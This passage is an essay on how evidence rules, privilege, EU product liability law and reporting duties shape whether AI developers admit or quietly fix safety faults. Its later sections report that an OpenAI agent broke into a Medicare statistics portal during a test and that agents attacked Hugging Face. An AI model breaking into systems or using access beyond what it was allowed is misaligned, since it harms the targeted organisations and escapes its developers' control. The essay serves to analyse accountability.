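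So the man can't point to the new line in the system prompt as proof that the old chatbot was defective. But a court may admit the same evidence for another purpose:

- Feasibility. If the company argues that nobody could have tested such long conversations, he may show that it started doing so a month later.
- Control. If he had used the chatbot through another firm's wellness app, and the company blames that firm, he may show that the company itself changed the chatbot's instructions.
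- Impeachment, which means contradicting a witness. If an engineer testifies that ten-message tests were all anyone needed, the longer tests may come in.

The first two apply only if the company disputes the point, so it can often keep evidence of the repair out of the trial by conceding that the repair was possible.

Federal courts disagree about whether a repair must be connected with the injury to be excluded from evidence. McQuillan contrasts two cases about medical products. In one, a woman lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later changed its label to warn against that. She argued that the new label was not a response to her injury, but the appeals court called the company's motive irrelevant and excluded the label. In the other, a trial judge handling claims about hernia mesh required some causal connection, because otherwise a change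 made ten years later might be excluded too.

A chatbot developer changes its product all the time, so the disagreement over whether a fix must be connected to the incident could matter a good deal. In a court that requires a connection, a company that slipped its fix into a routine update might find it harder to show that it was responding to the incident. Being open about the reason for a repair could help the defence in such a court.

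The rule also protects only steps taken after the injury in question. Suppose a woman is hurt in a long conversation six months after the man was. The company made its first patch before her injury, so the rule doesn't stop her from using that patch to show that the company already knew about the danger.

### The explanation has less protection than the repair

In *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics, Inc.* (2006), a Texas water authority sued the maker of equipment that removes salt from lake water. The trial court excluded the maker's documents about its investigations of faulty components. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Rule 407 did not justify excluding them and sent the case back. It reasoned that only the changes that follow an investigation, not the investigation itself, can make an accident less likely.

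Trial courts have had to decide how this applies to a report that both explains an accident and proposes fixes. *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, a 2017 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, concerned a root-cause report that an employer wrote two days after an accident involving a train. The judge left the account of the accident and its cause in evidence but ordered the parties to black out seven corrective actions, such as retraining staff and painting white lines on the tracks. The court in *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019) likewise admitted an investigation into a death in the line of duty, except for its recommendations. Other judges have admitted recommendations too.

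In these courts, a symptom patch gets more protection than reopening the safety argument. Rule 407 covers the patch. Reopening the argument also leads to repairs, but it produces findings about the cause as well, such as "our tests stopped at ten messages because somebody assumed that conversations are short." The rule encourages repairs but does much less for a company that also wants to record why they were needed.

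State rules vary. Massachusetts excludes the results of a defendant's own investigation into the causes of an accident, so the chatbot company's draft would be safer there. But *Rule 407* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove the defect. If a Texas court treated a chatbot as a product and its subscribers as purchasers, a developer that wrote to parents about wrong medicine doses would be giving them evidence against it. Its lawyers would have reason to worry, but the developer should still write to the parents, since children's lives may depend on it.

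The Fifth Circuit's reasoning also creates a problem for companies that make public claims about safety. The water authority was suing for breach of warranty, claiming that the product wasn't what the seller had promised, and the court thought Rule 407 had little to do with such a case. A buyer proves a breach by comparing the product with the promise. If a court treated "our chatbot does not encourage self-harm" as a warranty, an internal report that found the claim false would be very close to proof.

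### Investigations that nobody writes down

Two legal protections can help a company avoid some of these problems by keeping its analysis from the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and can extend to outside experts whom a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity covers documents that someone prepares because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

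Neither protection fits an ordinary engineering review very well. Many federal courts deny work-product protection to a document that the company would have produced in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. A report that helps engineers prevent the next failure is probably such a document, because a sensible company would want one even if nobody could sue.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how companies respond to cyberattacks, drawing on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. All 23 lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw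 ups".

Several lawyers linked the change to court decisions in 2020, including one against the bank Capital One, that made them less confident they could keep such reports private. One said he used to have a written report in about three-quarters of his cases and now had one in a quarter at most.

When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped shape it. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days because the lawyers didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers especially wanted to avoid written recommendations. One explained that if a report lists nine improvements and the client makes three, a later victim can point to the other six.

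The chatbot company's draft lists three other claims that need testing in long conversations. If the company tests only the self-harm claim, and the chatbot then encourages somebody's delusion, the draft will show that the company knew the delusion claim had lost its support. A lawyer could respond to this risk by insisting that the company run all the tests, but leaving the list out costs less.

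The investigators thought this secrecy did practical damage. When staff leave, the company loses any advice they heard but never received in writing. One investigator pointed out that he could hardly read aloud 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block. Technical staff also have a weaker case for a bigger security budget without written advice from an outside expert. Many of the lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough, though some of their colleagues disagreed. Investigators compared passing their advice to clients through lawyers to a game of telephone.

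The practice also biases what a company can learn from its own files. Some lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the victim's security had been good, and less willing when the findings were embarrassing. A company's reports will therefore overrepresent incidents in which it did well. If AI developers decide in the same way which incidents to write up, their published reports will have the same bias.

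Interviews can't establish how common a practice is across an industry, and Schwarcz and colleagues found many participants through insurers' lists of approved law firms, which probably favoured specialists in this kind of work. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, although they later sent participants a summary to check. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, also draws on 69 interviews, and three of the four authors are the same, so it isn't independent confirmation.

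The study also looks at companies that outsiders attacked, whereas the chatbot company's own product caused the harm. That could make its lawyers more cautious, since there is no outside criminal to share the blame. But the company may also need the analysis more. A firm can restore its computers after a cyberattack without working out why its security failed, but an AI developer that never writes down which assumption failed will probably use the same assumption to approve its next model.

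The lawyers may also be overestimating the danger. The vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and many of the lawsuits that are filed end before the other side can demand documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on confidentiality helps specialist law firms stay in charge of the response.

### What changes in Europe

The European Union is making a company's silence a weaker defence against product liability claims. Under the EU's 1985 rules, an injured person had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and EUbusiness reports that it also addresses the difficulty injured people have in gathering evidence about new technologies. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's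 *Liability for defective products*.

Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists three changes that are relevant to the choice between a quiet fix and an admission: companies have duties to disclose evidence, courts can sometimes presume that a product was defective, and liability extends to updates.

The liability for updates matters because a quick fix is an update. If the chatbot company's new classifier cuts off a user in the middle of a crisis and he comes to harm, the company may have to defend the fix as well as the original fault. This is a good reason to test the fix properly before releasing it.

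The disclosure duties are harder to assess. If a company must hand over its analysis, its lawyers have another reason not to let anyone write it. But if a court can hold missing evidence against the company, leaving the analysis unwritten is also risky. Much will depend on how courts treat a company that truthfully says it has no such document.

The directive may also take a while to affect chatbots. A developer that released a model in November 2026 and updates it every month will presumably argue that the old rules still apply, and an injured user will argue that the model is no longer the same product. The directive covers damage to people, so a business that loses money because of a faulty model will mostly have to rely on its contract.

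### Customers and investors

A company may stay silent for commercial reasons as well as legal ones. The chatbot company may have used the claim it now has to withdraw to sell its product to schools and clinics. Some of them will leave, and a competitor that has never tested its chatbot in a long conversation can keep advertising a clean safety record.

But customers can push a company to tell them more. Schwarcz and colleagues found that business partners sometimes ask for details after a cyberattack, and that some contracts require the company to provide them by a deadline. Lawyers commonly offered a short spoken update limited to the facts. That gives a partner enough information to protect its own systems, though perhaps not enough to decide whether to keep using the product.

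Investors' reactions may be harder to interpret. If a company's value falls on the day it announces a fault, investors could be reacting to the fault, the cost of repairing it, or the admission itself. Only a reaction to the admission would give the company a reason to make the same repair quietly.

### When silence costs more

A simple calculation brings these incentives together. Let *A* be the cost of admitting the fault. If the company stays quiet, there is a chance *p* that the truth comes out anyway, at a higher cost *C*. There is also an extra chance *q* of another incident, costing *H*, because nobody looked hard enough for the cause. Staying quiet is cheaper if:

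pC + qH < A

Suppose, using invented figures, that admitting the fault would cost $10 million, exposure $50 million and another incident $20 million. If the chance of exposure (*p*) is 10% and the chance of another incident (*q*) is 20%, staying quiet has an expected cost of $5 million plus $4 million, slightly less than admitting the fault. If *p* rises to 15%, the expected cost of staying quiet is $11.5 million, and admitting the fault becomes the better choice. A decent company would also count the harm to users, most of which never appears in its accounts.

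Outsiders can change three parts of the formula. They can make exposure more likely, as the Austin school district did with the cameras on its buses. They can also punish concealment more heavily or make admitting the error less damaging to the company.

Reporting laws mainly raise *p*. In the United States, a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure, including some information technology firms, to report certain cyberattacks to the Department of Homeland Security. A company doesn't lose its legal privileges by reporting. The law doesn't cover the self-harm chatbot, because nobody attacked the company's computers.

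A legal duty to investigate could also weaken the protection for what a company finds. In a case against Exxon, the plaintiff argued that Rule 407 shouldn't apply because federal regulations had required the company to investigate after an accident. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana concluded that the rule did not bar the evidence. If other courts accept that argument, legislators who want candid reports will have to write the protection into the reporting law.

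### What OpenAI told Australia, and when

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Early on 19 June, Australian time, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending during a test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal held no records of individual patients.

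Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. OpenAI sent the notice to an email address for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours.

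OpenAI said the delay between discovery and notification was due to "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, since the company had a lot of material to check. The dates don't confirm this explanation, but they show that OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and filled in the details later.

The notice described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server that an OpenAI model had found. This was accurate, and it was what the agency's engineers most needed to know. But the excerpts that Information Age published read much like a helpful researcher's report, even though an OpenAI agent had done something its developer didn't intend. A company can disclose enough for the victim to fix a vulnerability and still say very little about which of its own safety claims has failed.

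The government took time as well. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Officials rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the flaw until 19 September. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed. Governments can prefer to control the timing of bad news, although it makes sense to keep a flaw private while engineers fix it.

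By 18 September OpenAI had publicly disclosed six other incidents. The Australian public learned of the Medicare breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later that month. He called the delay and manner of notification unacceptable, and the government set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

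The delay clearly made things worse for OpenAI, because much of the anger was about the delay. It is harder to say how much prompt notice would have helped, because an American company's agent had broken into part of a cherished public institution, and many Australians would also have been angry if they had been told in June.

OpenAI's decision to disclose the breach counts strongly in its favour. Services Australia apparently knew nothing of the breach until the email arrived, so *p* in the formula was small, and a company determined to hide the breach might well have succeeded.

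News reports in September said OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, nearly two weeks before the email to Australia. A fixed limit is better than none, but the company decides when an incident is ready, and a major investigation could take much longer.

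### How much OpenAI has admitted elsewhere

OpenAI was more forthcoming about the attack on Hugging Face. It published a 37-page report and gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and that its report, unlike Hugging Face's, contained no code. Outsiders would need the prompt to judge whether the instructions had encouraged the attack.

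OpenAI was under some pressure to be this open. It published the report in the same month that 15 state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and two days after Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The subpoena came too late to have prompted the outside investigation, whose 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's report. The letter may have played some part, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

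OpenAI's wavering over whether the early signals "could have" or "should have" led to an earlier response also has some legal significance. Negligence depends on what a defendant knew or should have known, so "should have" is much more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. OpenAI deserves credit for using the stronger phrase at all.

### Separating learning from blame

Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, have each proposed a cybersecurity privilege so that companies can investigate honestly without creating evidence against themselves. It would protect communications between companies and their security experts, even if no lawyer is in charge. Sedona's version would let the opposing side in a lawsuit see the material if it had a substantial need and no other way to get the information.

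Schwarcz and colleagues object that both proposals cover too much, because they would also protect security work done before an attack. Their interviews gave little sign that fear of lawsuits was distorting that work, so protecting it would mainly hide negligence. The AI equivalent would be a developer withholding its pre-release test results from the people its product had hurt. Schwarcz and colleagues also object that both proposals do too little to help companies share what they learn, since a company that showed its report to an insurer or most regulators could still lose the privilege.

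One proposal would instead protect only the response to an incident, including discussions among a company's own engineers, and let the company share its findings without losing the privilege. It might also include a rule like Rule 407 to keep a company's response to a breach out of evidence. In return, companies would have to disclose more. A more ambitious version would use automatic tools to preserve logs and other evidence for victims and regulators, separately from the company's own investigation.

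The obvious criticism is that privilege helps the company more than the victim. Schwarcz and colleagues accept that the privilege they propose would weaken accountability on its own, and that a company able to choose what information it collects can also lose some of it deliberately. Some judges doubt that companies need the extra protection. The court in the Capital One case dismissed the concern that ordering a company to hand over its report would discourage proper investigations. The interviews suggest that the court was too optimistic, although they can't show how many investigations were worse because of the ruling.

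For AI, raw evidence may not be enough. The man could get the log of his conversation and still not learn that the company had never tested conversations longer than ten messages. A fair version of the bargain would also require the company to disclose which safety claim failed, what evidence it had relied on, and what it changed. The company could keep the frank discussion of who ignored whose warning private. As with the second grade for incidents, a regulator would have to require certain claims from every company, or companies could avoid disclosure by claiming less.

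The privilege also causes a problem when incidents recur. It would cover the chatbot company's review, because the review is a response to what happened to the man. But for the woman hurt six months later, that review is the best evidence of what the company already knew. Legislators could limit the privilege to lawsuits over the incident that prompted the review. The company's lawyers would still have some reason to keep the list of untested claims out of the draft, but they would also have a strong reason to make sure somebody tested those claims.
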